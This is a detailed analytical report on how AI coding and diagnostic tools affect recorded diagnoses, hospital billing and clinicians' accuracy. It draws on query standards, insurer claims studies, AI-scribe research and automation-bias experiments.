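When a documented diagnosis lacks support, the clinician responds to the query by confirming it with evidence, ruling it out or giving another explanation. In ACDIS and AHIMA's example, a doctor has recorded acute respiratory failure in a patient who is breathing 12 times a minute without effort and has near-normal blood gases on room air. The doctor may still confirm the diagnosis. The associations leave the final decision about which findings establish a diagnosis to the treating clinician, and they ask insurers not to treat the clinician's answer alone as grounds for taking money back. This position protects clinical judgement and also the hospitals that employ many of the associations' members. The standard is professional guidance with no legal force and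 does not bind government auditors.

### Software that asks for one click

ACDIS and AHIMA replaced their 2022 standard for queries in August 2026, after comments from nearly 200 individuals and groups. *Note from the ACDIS Director* (Hendren, 2026) quotes a member of the working group who wants the same standard for queries from people and from technology. A message counts as a query if it presents a clinician with a specific diagnosis to consider for a specific patient's visit, whatever the vendor calls it. General reference information does not count, and organisations should treat doubtful cases as queries.

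Read literally, this definition covers the five suggestions from CureMD's learned model, since each is a specific diagnosis for one patient. But software is not allowed to order a query's options in a way that steers the clinician, and a ranked list is meant to show which disease is most likely. The simplest solution is to show the doctor the ranking while she is choosing tests and send her a neutral query once the results are in. Medical device law and fraud law also apply, whichever design a company chooses.

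A query can meet the standard even if the clinician confirms the diagnosis with a single click. ACDIS and AHIMA set no minimum number of options, and one of their model queries offers only chronic respiratory failure and "other explanation", which the clinician has to specify. Accepting the named diagnosis therefore takes one click, while disagreeing requires typing. A prompt that offers only E11.9 with "yes" and "no" breaks the rule, but one that offers "type 2 diabetes" and "other" can comply, though a busy doctor may treat the two in much the same way. Developers can make disagreeing easier by adding one-click answers such as "repeat the test first" and "not clinically significant".

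Software should not fill in the answer in advance, for example by pre-ticking a diagnosis. A clinician's signature at the bottom of a visit note is weak evidence that they agree with diagnosis codes a program has inserted above it. ACDIS and AHIMA do not accept a doctor's cosignature on a dietitian's note as reliable agreement with the diagnoses in it, and the same reasoning applies to inserted codes.

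A rule that runs on every new result can also query the doctor too often. If a doctor has answered that an eGFR of 58 reflects a short illness, sending a second query just to get a different answer breaks the standard unless there is new clinical evidence. The program therefore has to store the answer and compare the next result with it. A reading of 57 a week later adds little, but a reading of 57 after three months is a good reason to ask again.

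Staff may not search old records for diagnoses to add to a current visit when nothing in that visit prompts the search. ACDIS and AHIMA call this "mining". A clinic can still look for patients with two low eGFR readings and invite them for a test, since the purpose is care. A prompt to add N18 during the visit for the sore knee would be harder to defend.

The organisation remains responsible for every query its software sends. ACDIS and AHIMA advise it not to assume that a vendor's tool complies, and to have staff review automated queries before they are sent or audit them regularly afterwards. An audit should measure how often doctors choose each answer. If 98% of them choose the first option, the auditor should check a sample of those diagnoses against the patients' results.

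## What happens to diagnoses and payments when coding is automated?

Hospitals and doctors who use AI to write notes and choose codes tend to bill more for the patients they see. Vendors advertise this increase, and insurers complain about it. It is unclear how many of the extra diagnoses are real. The largest studies can't settle this because they use insurance claims rather than patients' records.

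### What one anaemia code is worth

Suppose the 68-year-old woman goes into hospital for a major bowel operation. Her haemoglobin falls from 13 grams per decilitre before the operation to 9.8 afterwards. She feels well, needs no transfusion and goes home on time. If the surgeon writes "anaemia due to blood loss" in her notes, a coder adds D62 to the claim.

The hospital's payment is a base rate multiplied by the weight of her diagnosis-related group. CMS sorts major bowel operations into three groups by whether the patient has a major complication, an ordinary complication or neither. D62 counts as an ordinary complication. A disease the patient already had can also count as a complication. The base rate and weights here are invented, because CMS resets the real weights every year and private insurers negotiate their own rates.

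| Claim | Group | Weight | Payment at a base rate of $7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without D62 | No complication | 1.7 | $11,900 |
| With D62 | Ordinary complication | 2.5 | $17,500 |

The code adds $5,600, although the hospital treated her exactly as it would have without it.

Most codes have no such effect. About 25% of diagnosis codes count as complications, according to RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, and her diabetes code, E11.9, is not one of them. The effect is also not cumulative. If another code had already put her stay in the middle group, adding D62 would not change the payment. Software that searches records for missed diagnoses therefore raises payment the most when it finds a first complication in a patient who seemed to have none.

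### What the insurers found in hospital claims

Wennberg and colleagues analysed claims from April 2022 to March 2025 for Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans that cover about 62 million people. They included only types of stay with payment tiers and called a stay complex if its codes put it in one of the higher tiers. They compared the 10% of hospitals where the share of complex stays grew fastest with the rest.

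For deliveries, they made a separate comparison. They looked at how often hospitals recorded D62 and how often the women received a blood transfusion.

| Hospitals | Measure | April to June 2022 | January to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest-growing tenth | Complex stays | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| All others | Complex stays | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| D62 grew by more than 30% | Deliveries with D62 | 4.0% | 12.3% |
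| | Deliveries with a transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| D62 grew less or fell | Deliveries with D62 | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| | Deliveries with a transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

One plan also audited deliveries at a hospital system where D62 had risen from 2.9% of maternity admissions in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. The auditors worked with the plan's obstetrician and found that fewer than 20% of the cases met clinical criteria for the diagnosis. The brief does not give the number of charts or the criteria, and Wennberg and colleagues describe the system as one of the largest outliers in the country, so the result can't be applied to other hospitals.

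To estimate the cost, the researchers compared actual spending in the last year with what the plans would have spent if the share of complex stays had not changed since 2022–2023. They attribute about a fifth of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member to coding. They put the extra cost of the anaemia code alone at $22 million over the period of the study. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives $22 million as the cost in one year, so one of the descriptions is wrong.

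Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* estimates the national cost of aggressive AI-enabled coding at about $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. The brief covers only inpatient claims, so the outpatient figure, which is most of the total, must rest on other work.

In September 2026 the association published a second analysis with a larger estimate for its own companies. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reports that the companies paid $942 million more in 2024 and 2025 than they would have at the 2023 level of complexity, and that secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of that. The $942 million is a little under $5 per year for each of the more than 100 million people the companies cover.

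The September analysis looked closely at bowel surgery, where recorded partial blockages of the intestine rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and recorded acidosis, an excess of acid in the body, rose by 33%. Recorded anaemia also rose, while transfusions did not. Niasse's report doesn't give starting rates for either percentage, so the 55% could mean a rise from 2% of patients to about 3%, or from 20% to 31%.

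According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), the association wrote that such secondary diagnoses "may be derived from single laboratory values", which makes them easy for AI tools to find. A program can spot anaemia from one haemoglobin result or acidosis from one bicarbonate result, but doctors diagnose a partial blockage from symptoms and scans. The code for partial blockage had the largest reported rise, so laboratory values cannot be the whole explanation.

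### Whether AI caused the rise

The March study did not measure which hospitals used AI. Wennberg and colleagues list vendors' announcements and cite surveys showing that adoption grew over the same period. In one of these surveys, of 43 non-profit health systems in autumn 2024, 60% were testing or using software that turns conversations into notes and 45% were testing or using automated coding. If AI tools were this common, many of the slower-growing hospitals probably had them too. In that case, either the tools don't usually produce a jump of 13 percentage points, or something else about the fastest-growing hospitals contributed to theirs.

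Part of the rise also came before significant adoption, which the brief places after 2022–2023. By the last quarter of 2023, the fastest-growing hospitals had reached 54.2%, having already risen 7.4 of their 13 points. If "2022–2023" means only the first year of data, the rise before adoption was 3.5 points, still about a quarter of the total.

The researchers selected the fastest-growing tenth of hospitals after seeing how much each had grown, so some could be there by luck. A hospital needed only 500 admissions over the three years to be included, or about 42 a quarter, and at that size the share of complex stays would vary by about 8 points from one quarter to another by chance alone. Luck is probably not the main reason for the group's growth, though. It would make the first quarter unusually low and the last unusually high, with little movement in between, but the group's share rose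 in ten of the eleven quarterly steps.

Both cost estimates also assume that the share of complex stays would not have changed without AI. Wennberg and colleagues themselves cite research showing that hospitals recorded more complications from 2012 to 2016, and that Medicare stays moved towards higher-paying groups from 2014 to 2019. Some of the increase since 2023 is probably this older trend continuing, but the estimates count all of it as new.

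The association's spokespeople are more cautious than its headlines. Luke Chalker, who leads its data science, told CNBC that many factors affect coding intensity and that AI is "playing a role", according to Bot Mutiny. Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, said there "may be an element of correct coding" but thought upcoding more likely, as Muoio (2026) reported in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*. Insurers pay these bills and negotiate prices with the hospitals that send them, so they have a financial reason to favor upcoding as the explanation.

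### How much of the rise could be catching up

The published figures allow a rough test of Hashmi's concession. The fastest-growing hospitals were 4.4 points below the others in complex stays in 2022 and 4.4 points above them in 2025, after a rise of 13 points. A rise of 8.6 points would have matched the others' 2025 level. The remaining 4.4 points, about a third of the rise, put them ahead.

The delivery figures show a similar pattern. Transfusions roughly indicate how much serious bleeding a hospital treats, and they are harder to record by mistake than diagnoses.

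| Hospitals | D62 codes per transfusion, 2022 | D62 codes per transfusion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| D62 grew by more than 30% | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| D62 grew less or fell | 7.2 | 7.5 |

In 2022 the hospitals with fast growth recorded less anaemia for each transfusion than the others, which suggests they were missing some cases. By 2025 they recorded more. If they had matched the other hospitals' ratio in 2025, they would have recorded D62 in about 9% of deliveries, not 12.3%. By this measure, roughly half to two thirds of the rise brought them level with the other hospitals, and the rest took them past that level. This estimate assumes the other hospitals' recording was correct, but some of them may have been recording too much anaemia for years.

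Wennberg and colleagues describe the transfusion rate as flat, but it rose by half, from 0.8% to 1.2%. That increase is small only compared with the rise in recorded diagnoses. Even if every additional transfusion went to a woman with a newly recorded diagnosis, about 95% of the new diagnoses would not have involved a transfusion.

An anaemia diagnosis can be correct even if the patient had no transfusion. Doctors usually keep transfusions for haemoglobin below about 7 grams per decilitre and give iron for milder anaemia. Iron tablets rarely appear on hospital claims, so the study would count a woman whose anaemia was correctly diagnosed and treated with them as untreated. The researchers chose transfusions because claims record them reliably, but this measure captures only severe cases.

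The audit is better evidence because someone read the charts, but the two explanations could still both be partly true. If just under 20% of the 23.5% were valid, up to 4.7% of deliveries in that system really had this anaemia, while coders had recorded it in only 2.9% two years earlier. The hospital could have missed some cases in 2022 and recorded many more that weren't valid in 2024.

### The replies from hospitals and vendors

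The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published in August, calls the claims about AI and coding unsubstantiated. It gives four reasons for higher codes: patients are older and have more chronic disease, simpler care has moved out of hospitals and left them with sicker patients, the coding rules have changed, and AI makes codes more accurate. As evidence of sicker patients, it cites a rise of about 5% in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024.

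That evidence is partly circular. The case-mix index is the average weight of a hospital's diagnosis-related groups, so it rises whenever coders record more complications, whether or not patients are sicker. Adding D62 to the 68-year-old woman's claim, for example, would raise her hospital's index.

The other reasons probably explain some of the slow rise across all hospitals, but they do not fit the fastest-growing hospitals well. Women giving birth are not an ageing population, and births did not move to outpatient clinics between 2022 and 2025. The association also mentions revised rules for "evaluation and management", but these cover the codes for doctors' visits, which do not determine a hospital's payment for a stay. None of these reasons would explain why recorded anaemia tripled in one group of hospitals and barely changed in the rest.

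The association's criticism of insurers is better supported. Many insurers automatically lower the codes on doctors' claims without reading the records, and some present their members as sicker when a higher risk score would bring in more money. Medicare Advantage insurers have paid large settlements over diagnoses that raised their members' risk scores.

Vendors say that their tools correct years of under-recording and that the billing system is at fault, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026). Shawn Stack of HFMA, an association of hospital finance staff, similarly argues that the March study confuses better documentation with aggressive coding, because many tools only find conditions already in the record.

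Hospitals do miss real diagnoses. *Impact of Real-Time Comorbidity Capture on Clinical Escalation and Harm Prevention* reports under-recorded diseases among patients with signs of body-wide inflammation at one academic hospital. However, its researchers compared the hospital's records with published estimates of each disease's frequency that may not apply to such ill patients, and they did not check whether each missing disease mattered during the stay. The vendors have stronger support from the Belgian hospital that Heirman and colleagues studied, where human coders confirmed many of the extra diagnoses that a coding program had found.

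The vendors' advertising is also evidence that the tools change payments. Wennberg and colleagues collected examples. SmarterDx, which sells software for finding missed diagnoses, reports $11.3 million a year in new revenue for McLaren Health Care and $5.3 million for the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences. Arintra, which sells automated coding, reports 5.1% more revenue for Mercyhealth. These figures do not show whether the added diagnoses were correct.

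Christopher Whaley, an economist at Brown University who studies hospital coding, told CNBC that many of the new diagnoses are legitimate but some "clinically just don't really matter", according to Bot Mutiny. Both sides tend to overlook this possibility. The bowel surgery patient with a haemoglobin of 9.8 could be an example, because she is anaemic and the code is accurate, but her care did not change.

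### Studies of doctors known to use AI

The clearest independent evidence comes from doctors' offices, where researchers know who used AI and when. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) studied 1.2 million visits to 1,565 doctors at the University of California San Francisco, 698 of whom adopted an AI scribe to draft their notes. They compared the change in each adopter's billing with the change among non-adopters over the same weeks, which removes the effect of trends that affect all the doctors, such as new billing rules.

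The study measured billing in relative value units, which Medicare uses to price doctors' work. Adopters billed 1.81 more units a week than non-adopters, worth about $3,044 a year. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week, so much of the gain may have come from extra visits. The increase per visit was 0.04 units, or about $1.30 at the same price per unit. Insurers refused adopters' claims no more often than non-adopters'.

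The increase per visit is real but small, and the study cannot show whether it reflects upcoding. Doctors chose whether to use a scribe, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. The refusal rate is also a weak test of accuracy, since an insurer that doubts a code may pay less for it instead of refusing it. Holmgren and colleagues call for randomised studies and for research into whether the extra units reflect more care or better coding.

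Vendors' figures are about four times higher. Ambience, a scribe company, advertises $13,000 more per clinician per year. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites a report on the benefits of another scribe, Suki, in which a hospital group's revenue rose by $1,004 per provider per month, or about $12,000 a year. Vendors have reason to publish their best customers' results, and such reports often compare a practice only with its own past.

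The institute held a private workshop of hospitals, insurers, developers and officials in January 2026 and concluded that AI is increasing billing intensity. Its director, Caroline Pearson, told the Advisory Board (2026) that people from every side agreed in private that scribes raise coding intensity. Their agreement is useful evidence because hospitals and insurers have opposite interests. But the report's evidence about hospitals comes partly from the Blue Cross analyses, so it does not independently confirm them.

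Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* examined six health systems that had announced AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones. The analysis has no comparison group, and most of the period came before these systems could have used modern scribes widely. The billing rules for visits also changed in 2021. Trilliant had earlier found that level 4 visits by established patients rose 6.5 points at physicians' offices nationally between 2018 and 2023, so a large part of the increase would probably have happened without the scribes.

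If several hospitals buy software that suggests the more severe of two plausible codes, they will all overcode in the same way without anyone intending it. Trilliant argues that fraud is unlikely because it would need a conspiracy among unrelated health systems or their vendors, but that is a weak argument against overcoding in general.

These studies mostly measure the level of a visit, but insurers complain about diagnoses, for which the outpatient evidence is thinner. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite a cancer practice where recorded diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit with a scribe, and a Virginia health system that recorded 14% more of the diagnoses that raise Medicare Advantage risk scores. They stress that such increases need not be upcoding, because busy doctors often leave long-standing conditions out of their notes.

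### A study that could separate better recording from upcoding

Claims cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because both produce the same claims. Suppose a hospital recorded postpartum anaemia in 40 of every 1,000 deliveries before it bought an AI tool and in 123 afterwards, the same rates as the hospitals with fast growth. Here are two invented sets of facts that fit those totals.

| | Deliveries with the code | Of these, meet the criteria | Meet the criteria but have no code |
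|---|---|---|---|
| Better recording, before | 40 | 36 | 84 |
| Better recording, after | 123 | 111 | 9 |
| Upcoding, before | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Upcoding, after | 123 | 36 | 4 |

With better recording, 90% of the codes are valid both before and after the tool arrives, and the number of missed women falls from 84 to 9. With upcoding, the share of valid codes falls from 90% to 29%, and the tool finds nobody new. To tell the two apart, a reviewer needs charts with and without the code from both periods. Of 50 coded charts from after the tool arrived, about 45 would be valid under better recording and about 15 under upcoding. A review of 300 uncoded charts from before would find about 26 missed women under better recording and about one under upcoding.

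Hospitals and insurers should agree in advance on the criteria the reviewers use, and the reviewers should not know whether a chart comes from a hospital with AI. Otherwise each side will suspect the other's reviewers, as hospitals can reasonably suspect an audit that an insurer ran with its own obstetrician. For each valid diagnosis, the reviewers should also record whether anyone investigated, monitored or treated it, so that Whaley's accurate but unimportant diagnoses can be counted separately.

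The comparison also needs hospitals that adopted the tool at different, known times. A health system already installing the software could randomly choose which hospitals get it first. This would take little extra effort and avoid bias from hospitals choosing for themselves. Researchers could then use laboratory results to check the claim that patients are sicker. If women's lowest haemoglobin after birth was about the same before and after the tool arrived, an increase in anaemia codes cannot be due to more anaemia.

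Dai, Kvedar and Polsky propose random audits that compare a scribe's audio recordings of conversations with the signed notes. Such an audit can show whether a doctor mentioned a condition at all, but it would not help with D62 if the software took the diagnosis from a blood count. The Peterson Health Technology Institute lists a requirement to disclose AI use in coding as a possible policy. Disclosure would supply the information that the March study lacked.

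### How insurers respond, and who pays

The institute points out that even accurate codes raise total spending if prices stay the same, because those prices reflect the number of complications insurers expected to pay for. Its workshop participants generally supported lowering the prices of services to compensate.

Meanwhile, insurers are lowering the codes on individual bills. Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically paid for many level 4 and 5 visits at one level lower unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one, according to Dai, Kvedar and Polsky. The Advisory Board reports that these reductions average about $50 and that many insurers now apply them to doctors whose billing looks unusual. Missouri and Indiana have considered legislation to restrict insurers' use of AI to lower codes.

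These cuts may reduce the income of hospitals and practices without AI tools, even though the rules were written in response to other providers' software. According to the institute, these hospitals and practices are more often small, rural or independent.

The yearly update of hospital weights can have the same effect, because CMS bases them on the average cost of the patients in each group. In the bowel surgery example, suppose patients in the middle group cost the hospital $17,500 each. If other hospitals add to the group an equal number of mild cases that cost $11,900 each, the average falls to $14,700, and the weight eventually falls too. A hospital that records only serious complications would then lose $2,800 on each of its patients in the group.

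When a visit is billed at a higher level, patients who owe a percentage of the bill also pay more, and insurers raise the next year's premiums to cover the increases they expect. Whaley warns of an "administrative arms race" in which both sides buy expensive software that does not improve care.

### What a false diagnosis does to the patient

Nobody in this dispute has measured harm to patients. The insurers measured payments, and their claims data don't cover what happened to patients after billing. If the charts audited at one hospital system were typical, then of every 1,000 women who gave birth there in 2024, 235 had a diagnosis of acute blood-loss anaemia on the claim, and at least 188 of those women did not meet the criteria for it.

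A code on a claim does not always enter the record that later doctors read, but when it does, it can change their decisions. Anaemia from blood loss at delivery suggests a haemorrhage, and a woman who has bled heavily once is more likely to do so again. In her next pregnancy, an obstetrician who trusts a mistaken entry might unnecessarily advise against a birth centre, order extra blood tests or have blood ready for a transfusion. A life insurer that asks for her medical history would see the same entry.

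Vanessa Moldovan, who works on billing strategy at Magical, a company that sells AI automation to healthcare administrators, opposes fully autonomous coding. She worries that people are "in danger of trusting it too much" because diagnoses can become part of the medical record, Bot Mutiny reports. Her warning carries some weight because her employer sells such tools.

False codes can also mislead people who never meet the patient. Across all the hospitals in the March study, recorded postpartum anaemia rose from 6.8% of deliveries to 9.3% in three years, an increase of more than a third. A health department that relied on these codes might pay for a programme to reduce bleeding at birth, even though most of the increase came from changes in coding.

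Payment disputes do little to correct any of this. If an insurer rejects D62 and pays the lower rate, the hospital loses the $5,600 and the bill is correct, but the diagnosis stays in the 68-year-old woman's record unless someone at the hospital also removes it.

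## Do clinicians catch the software's errors?

A hybrid system relies on a clinician to reject its wrong suggestions, but clinicians miss many of them. In experiments, doctors often abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing wrong advice. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when available evidence shows it is wrong. How often it happens depends on how convincing the advice looks and how the software fits into the clinician's work.

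### Wrong suggestions for mammograms and chest X-rays

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested score for how suspicious it looked. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust them, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
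|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions did not come from a real AI product, although the radiologists believed they did.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing each patient's breathing failure. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged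 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used.

| | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

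Showing clinicians heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 lost points, which could be chance. Some heatmaps highlighted features unrelated to the diagnosis, such as low bone density, and clinicians still followed the model.

### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

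After adjustment, the group given faulty advice scored 14.0 points lower for diagnostic reasoning and 18.3 points lower for the top diagnosis. Those figures average over all six cases, but only three had faulty advice. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the faulty cases was about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis. Part of that gap exists because correct advice helped the other group on the same cases. A third group with no AI would have shown how many physicians the errors misled.

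*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured this more directly. First, 46 physicians, nearly all of them qualified dermatologists, answered each question alone. They then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

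In 48 decisions the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (65%).

| Did any cited source seem to support the wrong answer? | Decisions | Physician kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No | 25 | 23 (92%) |
| Yes | 23 | 8 (35%) |

These physicians resisted unsupported errors very well, but they were at risk of accepting a wrong answer when a source seemed to support it. The researchers did not assign the sources at random, though, so physicians who already had doubts may also have been quicker to see a source as supporting the answer.

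Physicians sometimes reach the same wrong diagnosis as the software without seeing its advice, because difficult cases mislead both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family physicians and simulated patients. When the AI assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations if the suggestion was visible and in 38.8% if it was hidden. Only the 17-point difference can count as automation bias, and even that could be chance. The physicians were more likely to list the right diagnosis with the assistant (74.6%) than without it (62.3%). The paper's affiliations include Medsys AI, the assistant's maker.

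### What an explanation can reveal

Heatmaps have done little to improve accuracy elsewhere. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

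Explanations in words may work better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output.

| Output | Accuracy compared with no AI | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25 to 31% |
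| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63 to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranked list, which is the format CureMD's model uses, had the worst results. Step-by-step reasoning did better partly because its answers were right in 80% of cases, compared with 65% for the first item on the ranked list. The difference between these two formats was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' backgrounds. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the harm when its answer was misleading.

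The SHAP values that CureMD shows beside its suggestions resemble the heatmap more than the step-by-step reasoning, because they show only what the model used. If the 68-year-old woman had eaten before her blood test, SHAP would attribute the "diabetes" suggestion mostly to her glucose of 133. That would accurately describe the model, and the doctor would probably find it convincing because high glucose does suggest diabetes. The model's inputs don't include whether she had eaten, so the doctor would find the mistake only by asking her.

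SHAP can still expose a model that relies on something absurd, if the doctor notices. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a way to test whether doctors do. The researchers shuffled the contributions attributed to different findings in an insulin dose recommendation, then showed clinicians the explanations without telling them that they were false. They used only ten cases, too few to establish how often clinicians notice.

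The confirming rule could give the doctor something easier to check by listing each criterion with the woman's result and date, and adding "fasting status not recorded". That would direct the doctor to the missing fact, though none of these experiments tested such a display.

### Three errors among sixty suggestions

In most of these experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than a usable product would be. If a program drafts 60 diagnosis codes a day for one doctor to approve and is right 95% of the time, she has to find three errors among 57 correct codes.

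If the doctor spends a minute comparing each of the 60 codes with the note, the work takes an hour, or 20 minutes for every error in the list. At ten seconds each it takes ten minutes, but that is only long enough to see whether a code looks plausible, and most wrong codes do. On about one day in five, the first 30 codes will all be right. A doctor who has approved hundreds of correct codes has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, so she is likely to look less closely.

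| Errors she catches | Wrong codes approved per day | Per year of 220 working days |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3 | 66 |
| 65% | 1.05 | 231 |
| 35% | 1.95 | 429 |
| None | 3 | 660 |

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians kept a correct answer 65% of the time overall, and 35% of the time when a source seemed to support the wrong one. Neither rate measures doctors approving codes.

The 90% row has some support from a trial in which errors were rare. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists saw 5,264 predictions, of which 120 (2.3%) were wrong. In 12 of those 120 cases (10%), the outcome met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an error. But the pathologists had the tissue in front of them and knew they were in a trial, whereas a doctor approving codes at the end of a clinic has only the note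 and her memory of the patient.

Time pressure may make errors from wrong AI advice larger without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and the key question was whether it exceeded 25%. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI (about 7%), wrong advice moved an expert from the right side of that threshold to the wrong side. In another 29, correct advice fixed a mistake. Under time pressure, wrong advice caused these switches about as often, but the estimates were further from the truth.

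Most alerts need no action, so clinicians learn to dismiss them all, a habit called alert fatigue. In the Seoul system for anticoagulant prescriptions, 402 of 522 alerts led to no intervention. Doctors who approve every suggestion and doctors who dismiss every alert are both right most of the time, so both habits are hard to break.

### When the clinician decides and the software reviews

Software can also check for mistakes in what the clinician has already written. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that does this. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. As the officer fills in the record, GPT-4o reviews it in the background and returns a green tick, a yellow bell the officer may ignore or a red pop-up the officer must acknowledge. The officer makes the final decision.

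*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not. The paper counts 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians, who did not know which group a visit came from, rated 5,666 of the visits. They found 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool, or about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits. The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

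The tool did little until Penda worked on how clinicians used it. In the first month, 35 to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the comparison group, whose alerts the system recorded but did not show. Penda then sped up the software, coached clinicians and told each one how they ranked. The share fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. Diagnostic errors were 6% lower with the tool in the first month, which could be chance, and 16% lower afterwards.

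An early version of the software checked the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the check to when the clinician finishes each part of the record.

In a later randomised trial at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the benefit is small or absent. Experts who reviewed 2,000 records judged diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate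 more often with the tool. One reason this did not clearly reduce treatment failure may be that most primary care patients recover anyway.

A panel examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 918 of them safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 284 cases. Since most of the advice was sound, the main problem here was that clinicians used too little of it.

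Individual patients can still benefit greatly. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi credits the tool with helping her find signs of a heart defect in an infant. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

The two arrangements fail differently when nobody is paying attention:

| | Software proposes, clinician approves | Clinician decides, software reviews |
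|---|---|---|
| The software is wrong and the clinician is inattentive | The wrong diagnosis enters the record | The clinician's own diagnosis stands |
| The clinician would have been wrong and is inattentive | The software's right answer enters the record | The clinician's mistake stands |
| The software has nothing to suggest | The diagnosis may be missed | The clinician may take silence for approval |

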